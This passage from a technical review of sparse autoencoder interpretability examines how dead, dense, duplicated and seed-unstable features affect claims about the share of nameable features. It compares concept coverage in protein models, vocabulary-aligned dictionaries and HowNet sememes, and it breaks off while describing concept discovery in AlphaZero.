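| How often the feature activates, on average | Chance of no activation in 10 million tokens | Chance of no activation in 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million tokens | Under 0.01% | Almost zero |
| Once in 12 million tokens | 43% | 0.02% |
| Once in 100 million tokens | 90% | 37% |

In the largest Claude dictionary, a concept mentioned once in 12 million tokens (the middle row) has roughly an even chance of having its own feature, but a feature that activates that rarely has a 43% chance of looking dead in the researchers' sample. Some of the 65% of features they counted as dead may therefore be working features for rare concepts. In real text, mentions of a rare subject tend to cluster in a few documents, so long gaps between them are more likely than the formula implies.

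Other researchers use different thresholds. Barez and colleagues give the example of counting a feature as dead if it is active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens, though they say the threshold should depend on the situation. A feature that activates once in 100,000 tokens would be dead by that rule, even though it would activate about 100 times in a sample of 10 million. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as live only if it activates at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000.

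*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) counts a feature as live if its encoder weights and its direction have a cosine similarity above 0.1, regardless of its activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Two studies' shares of live features may therefore have very different features in the denominator.

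### What dense features do

Dense features are few, but they can dominate the weighted share. They are also hard to name from examples, because a feature active on a third of all tokens has examples of nearly everything.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are just a by-product of training. They took a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, removed the part of the activation space spanned by its dense features, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the part spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model.

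The researchers identified six kinds:

| Kind | What it follows |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | A part of the activation with little direct effect on which token comes next |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
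| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most |

Some of these have a clear function. When the researchers removed the directions of certain nullspace features, the model's predictions became noticeably more or less certain, though removing others had little effect. The principal-component features help with reconstruction but have no obvious meaning.

The context-binding features show that a feature can have a function but no fixed name. One pair of these features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers strengthened one feature of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that feature had tracked in that text.

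A language model then judged which feature's examples each continuation resembled. The judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases, depending on the pair, when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The label "casinos" would therefore fail on new texts, and "the current topic" would not predict where the feature is active. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these features follow some general property that is hard to put into words.

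The six kinds cover fewer than half of the dense features. Some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and the researchers don't claim that all dense features are meaningful.

Their figures also indicate roughly how much dense features affect each denominator. In layer 25, 21 dense alphabet features made up 20% of all dense features, which implies a total of about 105. That is only 0.6% of the 16,384 features in the dictionary, so the ordinary nameable share would hardly change if nobody could name any of them. But each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so together they account for over ten active features per token on average.

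*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* reduces the number of dense features by penalising them during training. A commenter on the post objected that dense features might jointly describe a part of the activation space that is always in use. If so, splitting them into rarer features could improve label scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model. The retraining experiment gives this objection some support.

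### Duplicates and opposite pairs

Many dense features come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two entries to cover both ends of one line. Sun and colleagues found such a partner for most features that are active on more than 30% of tokens. Counting entries therefore includes each of these lines twice, and a person who understands one end of a line can probably name both features.

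Close copies that point in the same direction appear to be less of a problem. Sun and colleagues found none among the dense features, and Lim and colleagues found that near-duplicates were rare in all their dictionaries. Feature splitting can still give one concept many entries, but those entries respond to different examples.

With artificial data, researchers can measure duplication exactly because they know the true directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) matches each feature to the closest true direction, then divides the number of different directions matched by the number of features. If the closest directions to four features are "dog", "dog", "cat" and "snow", the result is 3/4. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, because its true directions are unknown.

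### Training the same dictionary twice

Even a dictionary without duplicates is only one of many that training could have produced. Training starts from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping the model, the data and the data's order the same.

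One study compared two dictionaries by pairing each feature with a unique counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. It did this once with the encoder weights and once with the feature directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while two of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

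The researchers then trained the Pythia dictionary with nine seeds. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary, or roughly 11,500, had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine runs found over 100,000 features that appeared in only one dictionary.

Features found in only one run can still be meaningful. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its counterpart in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. But features that appeared in more runs had better label scores on average.

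Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature reappears. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and checked, for each feature in one dictionary, how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the dictionary's design:

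| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

We can't compare these figures directly with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder weights to match and used different models and dictionary sizes. But in both studies the older ReLU design was more stable than TopK, though it reconstructed the activations less well in the GPT-2 comparison. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionary, but only to about 8%.

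Unstable features seem to matter less than stable ones. Their labels refer to substrings more often (39% compared with 11%), and switching off many unstable features reduced the dictionary's accuracy less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. But unstable features are not random noise, because together they span nearly the same region of the activation space in each run, even though the individual features differ. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports the same pattern for dense features.

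Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their dictionaries recovered the other 80 directions in almost every run, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. So a dictionary that lacks a feature may still contain the same information in another form.

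Agreement between seeds also helps because people can name features even in random networks, but the share of features that reappeared across seeds collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights. A nameable feature that reappears across seeds is therefore better evidence of something the model learned than one with only a good label.

The share of features that reappear across training runs also depends on whether dead features are counted. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia 70M with three seeds. With 64 features active at a time, 64% of features reappeared in both other runs. With 256 active, only 3% of all features did, but 79% of the dictionary was dead by their rule, and 16% of the live features reappeared.

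### Does a larger dictionary settle the matter?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries don't converge on one correct set of features. They define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. If they are right, researchers can't assume that the differences between small dictionaries will disappear in larger ones.

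Leask and colleagues tested completeness by inserting features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Features unlike anything already in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. They tested whether features can be divided by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general, and advise trying several and using whichever suits the task.

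Paulo and Belrose's results support this, since larger dictionaries overlapped less from one seed to another. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a list of the features a model actually uses.

Peng and colleagues give the strongest reply. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* directions from one fixed set, and that inputs combine those directions in enough different ways. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* features. In this sense, the original set is the only efficient one. On their account, small dictionaries mix several true features, and larger ones separate them. For example, one feature in a dictionary of 4,096 features was active on both mathematical transformations and the Transformers films, while a dictionary of 131,072 had separate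 features for the two.

They also found that about 70% of the feature directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. This is hard to explain if dictionaries are arbitrary. But it concerns only about 3,000 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and these tend to be common. The proof also assumes that a fixed set of directions exists, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. There is good evidence that the common features belong to the model, but much weaker evidence for the rare ones, which make up most of a large dictionary.

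A claim that people can name 70% of "the model's features" is therefore about one dictionary. Another seed would replace many of the entries, and another size would change both their number and how finely they divide the same information. Counting only features that reappear across seeds would make the result less arbitrary. It would probably also raise the nameable share, because stable features have better label scores.

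### Making dictionaries more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary from several training runs. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several dictionaries first.

Lim and colleagues offer a way to identify stable features with less compute, using six measurements from a single run. Their classifier separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 using only how often each feature activates. The most useful single measurement was a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. The method predicts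 which features will reappear but does not increase the number that do.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights when training TopK dictionaries for Pythia 70M. The share of live features that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 features active at a time, the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of matching features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Most of the increase in the share therefore came from the drop in live features.

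Of 300 surviving features sampled from the penalised dictionary, only 185 received a valid description, compared with all 300 sampled from the ordinary one. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a suitable dictionary size. They think an ordinary dictionary of about 1,500 features might learn much the same things, but they have not yet compared the two.

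## What do studies that measure both directions find?

A few studies have measured both directions on the same model. In the protein models below, the share of listed concepts that match a feature in the dictionary is usually larger than the share of features that match a listed concept. Much of that gap comes from the difference in size, because a few hundred concepts can't account for most of a dictionary with ten or twenty thousand features unless each concept matches dozens of them.

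### Clusters of activations in BERT

In 2022, before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers made a similar comparison on BERT, an early language model from Google, and related models. They sorted activations into 1,000 clusters and checked how many matched a linguistic category. About 30% matched a part-of-speech tag. With coarser tags, about 50% of the same clusters matched. For example, a cluster that contains both "dog" and "dogs" matches "noun" but not "singular noun" or "plural noun".

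The researchers also measured coverage in the other direction, by checking which tags had a matching cluster. Merging tags affects this figure too, because it shortens the list of tags.

### InterPLM and 433 protein concepts

Biologists have annotated hundreds of thousands of proteins by hand, which gives researchers a ready-made list of concepts. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2, which has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers in each layer. They trained a dictionary of 10,240 features on each layer and compared the features with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function).

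The ordinary F1 score doesn't work well here because a domain can be hundreds of amino acids long. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, so its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1.0. The rule is lenient because the feature doesn't show where the domain starts or ends.

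A feature matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins:

| | Most matching units in any layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2,548 | 143 (33%) |
| Neurons | 46 | 15 (3%) |
| Features of a model with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a random baseline, the shuffled protein model. None of its features matched a binding site or a domain. Hundreds responded to a single kind of amino acid, which is expected because a random network preserves the identity of its input. This result is much clearer than in language models, where Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks often had accurate labels.

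The 33% may be too high for any single dictionary, because Simon and Zou's list of matched concepts combines all six layers. They also chose each layer's dictionary from 20 candidates by how well it matched the database.

The share of features that people can name is less clear. The preprint reports that Swiss-Prot concepts label under 20% of features, but 2,548 out of 10,240 is 25%. (It also gives the dictionary size as 10,420 in one place, which would make the share 24%, but this is probably a slip because the dictionary has 32 features for each of the 320 numbers, or 10,240 in total.) The 2,548 may be a count of pairs of a feature and a concept, which is how the methods section describes the counting. A feature that matches two concepts would then count twice, and the number of different features would be below 2,548.

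### Labelling the features that the database missed

People can still name some of the features that match none of the 433 concepts, because these features respond to things that biologists know well. Three of them are active at particular sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

To label such features, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a random sample of 1,200 features:

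1. For each feature, they chose about 40 proteins that covered the whole range of activation strength, including some that left the feature off.
2. They gave Claude each protein's database entry, the feature's highest activation in that protein, and the positions and types of the amino acids where it was most active. Claude wrote a description of the pattern.
3. They gave Claude the description and the database entries of other proteins, and asked it to predict the feature's highest activation in each one.

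The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. Descriptions were about as accurate for features that matched Swiss-Prot concepts poorly as for those that matched well (the correlation between description accuracy and Swiss-Prot match was only 0.11). If the pass mark were a correlation of 0.72, half of the sampled features would count as nameable, compared with under 20% using the database alone.

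This test is easier in some ways than the tests of text labels described earlier. Claude predicted one number per protein, so it didn't have to show where in the protein the feature is active. It could also look up relevant facts in the database entries. The researchers left out features for which they found fewer than 20 strongly activating proteins, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

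The database also lacks some labels, which can lower a feature's measured precision and therefore both shares. For example, one feature responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activate it have the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. A second database, InterPro, lists the pattern for the remaining protein, so the feature was probably right and Swiss-Prot incomplete.

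### The same test on a larger model

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the InterPLM matching rule to two sizes of ESM-2, with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Their list had 476 concepts, and each dictionary had 20,480 features, with about 100 active at a time. They tried two designs:

| Model and design | Concepts covered | Matching pairs | Pairs per covered concept |
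|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Matryoshka | 233 (49%) | 2,677 | 11.5 |
| 3 billion, TopK | 233 (49%) | 2,461 | 10.6 |
| 8 million, Matryoshka | 72 (15%) | 287 | 4.0 |
| 8 million, TopK | 95 (20%) | 844 | 8.9 |

Model size affected coverage much more than dictionary design did. The larger model scored higher on over 400 of the 476 concepts, by 0.25 on average. All four dictionaries have the same number of features, so its higher scores can't come from having more features to search.

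Coverage also varied widely by type of concept. The Matryoshka dictionary for the larger model covered 75% of the 256 domains, but only 35% of the 55 regions, 33% of the 15 kinds of zinc finger and 16% of the 37 short motifs. Overall, it covered 61% of these 363 concepts. If the list had contained equal numbers of each type, coverage would have been 40%. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, since a feature has many more chances to be active somewhere in a long domain than in a motif of several amino acids.

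### How the two shares are linked

Parsan and colleagues report coverage but not a nameable share. We can nevertheless put a limit on it. Let *C* be the number of concepts on the list, *K* the number covered, *F* the number of features, and *L* the number of features that the list can name. If each named feature has exactly one concept, then:

$$\frac{L}{F} = \frac{K}{C} \times \frac{C}{F} \times \frac{L}{K}$$

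The *K*s and *C*s on the right cancel, so the equation is always true. In words:

$$\text{nameable share} = \text{concept coverage} \times \frac{\text{concepts}}{\text{features}} \times \text{mean features per covered concept}$$

In the invented example with 10 animals and 40 features, coverage was 80% and each covered animal had one feature, so the equation gives 0.8 × 10/40 × 1 = 20%. The equation counts only names from the list. Volunteers also named four features for things not on the list, so the nameable share was 30%.

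For the Matryoshka dictionary of the larger ESM-2 model, treating every pair as a different feature gives:

$$0.489 \times \frac{476}{20{,}480} \times 11.5 \approx 13\%$$

The dictionary has features for 49% of the concepts on the list, but the list provides names for at most about 13% of the dictionary's features. Most of this gap arises because the dictionary has far more features than the list has concepts. If each of the 476 concepts had exactly one feature, coverage would be 100%, but only 2.3% of the features could be named. To name every feature, the concepts would need an average of 43 features each.

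The 13% is an upper limit because one feature can form several pairs. For example, a feature for one type of zinc finger might match both that type and a broader entry for all zinc fingers, which adds two pairs but only one named feature. If each named feature matches *s* concepts on average, the true share is 13% divided by *s*, or about 9% if *s* is 1.5. The published totals don't determine *s*. They show only that at least one concept matches 12 or more features, since the average is 11.5 per concept.

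The limit is also a percentage of all dictionary entries, including any dead ones. If half were dead, the upper limit for live features would be 26%.

In InterPLM, one concept can match several features. For example, three features match the barrel-shaped section of certain bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first responds almost only to that kind of barrel, while the other two respond to other barrels as well. All three count as named, but "barrel" would be a more accurate name for the last two.

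### What a longer list does

A longer list can't reduce the number of features it names, as long as the matching rule stays the same. But it can lower coverage, because every new concept adds one to the denominator. The table shows what would happen if a researcher added 100 concepts to the list of 476, assuming that every pair involves a different feature:

| Change to the list | Concept coverage | Nameable share |
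|---|---|---|
| None | 233/476 = 49% | 2,677/20,480 = 13.1% |
| 100 concepts, none with a feature | 233/576 = 40% | 2,677/20,480 = 13.1% |
| 100 concepts, 20 with five features each | 253/576 = 44% | 2,777/20,480 = 13.6% |
| 100 concepts, 80 with five features each | 313/576 = 54% | 3,077/20,480 = 15.0% |

Adding concepts to a list raises coverage only if the dictionary covers a larger share of the new concepts than of the old ones. Long lists tend to contain rarer concepts, which are less likely to have features, so lengthening a list will often lower coverage while raising the nameable share.

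Some of that increase could come from luck, because each added concept gives every feature another chance to match something. A list of thousands of concepts therefore needs a random baseline.

### RumiFold and its random baseline

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a much longer list in *RumiFold* and did include such a baseline. RumiFold is a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-8B, that they trained further to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins and answer questions about them. It receives each protein as a set of vectors from a separate protein model, ESM-C. It then stores its own information about each amino acid and uses it when answering.

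The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the stored information before and after teaching the model to predict proteins' functions. For comparison, they trained another dictionary on the ESM-C vectors. They checked the features against 562 concepts that apply to single amino acids and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins, such as membership of a protein family. They labeled a feature with a concept only if it predicted that concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

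| Dictionary trained on | Live features with a label | Domains, repeats and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) | All three groups (of 389) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C vectors | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 | 61 (16%) |
| RumiFold, before function training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 | 95 (24%) |
| RumiFold, after function training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 | 118 (30%) |

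In the untrained dictionary, 1.1% of features passed the labelling rule. If a similar share of the trained features passed by chance, they would account for about 8% of RumiFold's labels. This baseline uses a trained language model with an untrained dictionary, so it doesn't show how many nameable features a dictionary would find in a random network.

The ESM-C dictionary has the most labelled features, but it covers about half as many of the 389 concepts as the final RumiFold dictionary. Lu and colleagues explain that most of the labelled ESM-C features detect protein families. These features raise the share of features with labels but don't cover any binding or active sites. The final RumiFold dictionary has fewer labelled features, but they cover more kinds of site. For example, one detects the histidines that bind ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96.

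We can't put these figures into the equation above, because the labels come from the full list of 9,276 concepts and the coverage counts from only 389. At most about 2,245 of the 16,384 features have a label (13.7%, if all are live), so if each has only one, at least three quarters of the concepts on the full list have no feature of their own. The list is more than half as long as the dictionary, so its length doesn't explain the low nameable share as well as it does for ESM-2.

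The unlabelled features may still be important. Lu and colleagues replaced the stored information with the dictionary's reconstruction and had the model predict protein functions again. Its F1 fell only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.774. The features together therefore preserve most of the information needed for this task, though the database has names for fewer than one in seven of them. The researchers didn't switch off individual features, so we don't know how much the named ones contribute to the predictions.

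### Training features to have names

A researcher can also raise the nameable share by changing how the dictionary learns. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, did this with GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Each token *v* in a model's vocabulary has an input embedding **w**ᵥ. The researchers measured how close each feature's direction **d**ᵢ comes to the nearest embedding:

$$s_i = \max_v \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{w}_v)$$

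They named the feature after that token. During training, they added a term to the loss that rewards high values of *s*ᵢ:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} - \lambda \times \text{average of } s_i$$

A feature counts as aligned if *s*ᵢ is at least 0.8. If *A* is the set of aligned features, *F* the number of features, *V* the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and *v*ᵢ the token nearest to feature *i*, the two shares are:

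$$\text{alignment rate} = \frac{|A|}{F} \qquad \text{vocabulary coverage} = \frac{|\{v_i : i \in A\}|}{V}$$

The numerator of the second formula counts different tokens, so two features named "Street" add only one.

In the first 11 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 89% to 94% of features were aligned, and they covered roughly 53% to 56% of the vocabulary. In the first layer of Llama, 119,016 of 128,256 features were aligned, with 77,371 different names. The researchers gave each dictionary as many features as the vocabulary has tokens, so the middle term of the equation linking the two shares is 1:

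$$92.8\% = 60.3\% \times 1 \times 1.54$$

The equation is exact here because every aligned feature has one name. The nameable share is higher than coverage because the list is as long as the dictionary and many tokens have more than one feature. Parsan and colleagues' figures imply the reverse for ESM-2.

These names depend almost entirely on the added term. In a standard GPT-2 dictionary, most features scored 0.1 to 0.2, and none reached 0.8. Both dictionaries explained 96.5% of the variance on average, so reconstruction quality is no reason to prefer the one with names. The method worked less well in the middle layer of Llama the researchers tested, and the last layer had little alignment.

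The extra term did not make the reconstructions worse, which may seem surprising. When the researchers instead fixed every direction to a token's embedding, the average variance explained on GPT-2 was −0.43, worse than always predicting the average activation. That version also lacked the adjustable starting point of the other dictionaries, which may have contributed. The unaligned features may therefore account for much of the aligned dictionaries' reconstruction quality. At an alignment rate of 93%, GPT-2's dictionary would have about 3,500 unaligned features, more than four for every number in the model's activations.

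Dead features could also inflate the alignment rate, which counts them. Because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction, the added term can move them towards an embedding without increasing the reconstruction error. Weighting each feature by how often it activates would show whether the aligned features contribute much to the reconstruction.

Knowing that a feature's direction is close to a token's embedding also doesn't tell us which inputs activate the feature. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the names predict activity in new texts, though the few sentences they selected as examples are encouraging. In one about a café on Baker Street, features with names such as "located", "Street" and "corner" were active around the relevant words. The researchers describe a name as a starting point for studying a feature, not an explanation of it. The alignment rate is therefore not comparable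 with the share of features found nameable using tested labels.

### Matching features to basic units of meaning

Another way to test coverage is to use concepts meant to be as simple as possible. HowNet is a database in which experts describe words using a limited set of basic meanings, called sememes. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared 2,135 of these with features, which they call atoms, from every layer of three language models. If people and models build concepts from the same basic parts, each sememe might have its own feature.

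The researchers treated each sememe as a set of words and phrases, and each feature as the set of entries that activate it. For every sememe, they first found the single feature with the highest F1 in any layer. They then built a group of features:

1. They kept only features for which at least half of the activating entries belong to the sememe.
2. They added the feature that raised the F1 of the combined set most.
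3. They repeated this until no feature raised it further or the group reached 800 features.

| Model | Mean F1 of best feature | Mean F1 of group | Mean features in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

The search settled on a single feature for only about 1% of sememes. The best single features had a precision of 0.62 to 0.69 but a recall of only 0.23 to 0.27, so they usually responded to a small part of the sememe. Hu and colleagues conclude that features represent finer distinctions than sememes do, and that the model combines these features into human concepts. In the chess models, many features together also described a board that single features described poorly.

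The scores for groups call for more caution. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained a dictionary of about 147,000 features on each layer, using about 123,000 entries from HowNet. Each dictionary therefore had more features than training examples, which could encourage features that respond to only a few entries. The search covered features from all 26 layers, nearly four million in total, and used the same entries to build and score the groups.

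Under these conditions, even a meaningless category could score well. Suppose we pick 50 entries at random, and for each one there is a feature that is active on it and on one entry outside the set. Every such feature passes the filter. Together, the 50 features cover the whole set and 50 other entries, giving a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The real groups score higher, at 0.81, but that is much closer to 0.67 than to 0.31.

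Hu and colleagues checked whether groups that draw on a wider range of layers score higher, and found almost no relationship. That check doesn't address the problem of having so many features to choose from. Running the same search on random sets of entries, or scoring each group on entries the search didn't use, would give a more useful baseline.

Some individual results are still convincing. Two features were enough to find all eight entries for the sememe "Malawi". The only extra entry they found was "Kwacha", the name of Malawi's currency, which the researchers judged HowNet should have included under that sememe. The sememe "capital", however, needed 126 features in Gemma 2 9B, so it is hard to say that the model has a unit for "capital" in the same sense.

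The researchers also tested the other direction, whether single features have a consistent meaning. They sampled ten features from each dictionary, including dictionaries for two image generators, and rated each feature by the share of its activating examples, up to ten, that fit one specific description. Dictionaries whose features were easier to tell apart mathematically tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, data and design. But these ratings are averages from dictionaries trained on other data, so we can't combine them with the HowNet results to compare the share of concepts the model represents with the share of features people can name.

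### When the true list is known

Swiss-Prot, a vocabulary and HowNet are all lists that people or companies made for other purposes. With artificial data, researchers have the correct list. Let *U* be the measure from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench*, the number of different true directions that the features match divided by the number of features. If there are *F* features and *T* true directions, and all the matches are close, then:

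$$\text{concept coverage} = U \times \frac{F}{T}$$

In the earlier example, with features for "dog", "dog", "cat" and "snow", *U* was 3/4. If the data has ten true directions, coverage is 3/4 × 4/10 = 30%, but the nameable share is 100% because all four features have a correct name. A dictionary that is small compared with the true list can therefore have low coverage and a high nameable share. The protein dictionaries are large compared with their lists, which makes high coverage and a low nameable share more likely. Nobody knows *T* for a real model, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two shares would remain with a complete list.

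A complete list of concepts would not necessarily let people name every feature. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with unequal frequencies, each dictionary had as many features as there were true directions, but three of the four designs recovered at most 9% of those directions. At least 91% of the features in those three dictionaries must therefore have duplicated a recovered direction or matched no true direction.

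## Are unnamed features concepts that humans lack?

Some unnamed features may represent concepts that people lack, but a missing name is weak evidence of this because there can be more ordinary reasons for it. Researchers have found concepts in a chess program that were apparently new to grandmasters, but the grandmasters seem to have been able to learn them.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

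In 2022, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, represented the concepts that humans have and the concepts that machines have as two overlapping circles, *H* and *M*. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from this picture in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Their example of something in *M* but not in *H* comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol surprised expert players. They suggest that a general pattern unknown to people may lie behind the move.

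Hewitt and colleagues also expect that concepts humans and models seem to share will differ on close inspection. OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript *M*, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

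People may be able to learn a concept they lack today. Nobody had the concept "smartphone" a century ago, for example, but people could have learned it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore define alien concepts more narrowly, as concepts that matter to the model's computation and are effectively impossible to translate into human terms. Hewitt and colleagues use the word more broadly. They describe the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction under the narrower definition.

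They argue for inventing new words because long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. Without the word "house", for instance, we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language may exist for every machine concept, so their argument doesn't depend on any concept being untranslatable.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the name explanatory optimism to the view that people can understand what matters in a model. It comes in two versions:

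- **Strong:** people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain class.
- **Weak:** people can understand most of what is important for its behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both as conjectures and give no arguments for either. They also leave the "certain class" undefined. They hope someone will develop a theory like the one in computer science, where any universal computer can run any other computer's programs if it has enough time and memory.

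The strong version is limited because it allows people as much time as they need, along with notes and other tools, so it could be true even if the explanation of one feature took a lifetime to read. The weak version depends on how we measure "most", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained as one possible measure. If people understood features that accounted for 90% of the variance, the weak version might count as true, even though the other 10% could still contain the cause of a rare but serious failure.

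They regard the weak version as necessary for research that explains networks from the inside. If it is false, people doing this research should consider changing direction.

### Other reasons for a missing name

Before calling an unnamed feature a new concept, we should rule out simpler explanations. Each suggests a different test:

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The label is poor | Ask people to find the odd one out among examples, without using a label |
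| Dictionary training created the feature | Retrain with other seeds, and compare with a network that has random weights |
| The feature is a fragment of a familiar concept | Check whether it matches that concept when combined with other features |
| Only experts know the concept | Show the examples to specialists and search their databases |
| The feature's role is visible only in outputs | Strengthen the feature or switch it off, and describe how the output changes |
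| The concept is new to people | Teach it with examples, and see whether people can recognise or use it in new cases |

Several explanations can apply to the same unnamed feature. Biologists immediately recognised some of the protein features that had no database match, so whether a feature gets named depends heavily on who examines it. Dead features need none of these explanations, because they have no examples to name.

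Some of the tests can also mislead. A feature that reappears with every seed could still result from the training method, because the sparsity penalty favours features such as "A only" and "B only" in every run. A feature that people can't name from its inputs might have a simple effect on the output, though that effect might be visible in some texts and not others.

People usually did better than Claude in Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, so the test gave little evidence of patterns that only a machine could recognise. But the tested features came from a very small language model, and a more capable model could have more unfamiliar concepts.

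### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero therefore developed some of the same concepts as human players independently.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked. They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before choosing a move, so for each position they compared the continuation it chose with a worse one from the same search. They used these comparisons, rather than a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions.

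Let **z**ₜ⁺ be the activation after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and **z**ₜ⁻ the activation after *t* moves of the worse one. The researchers looked for a direction **v** that satisfies:

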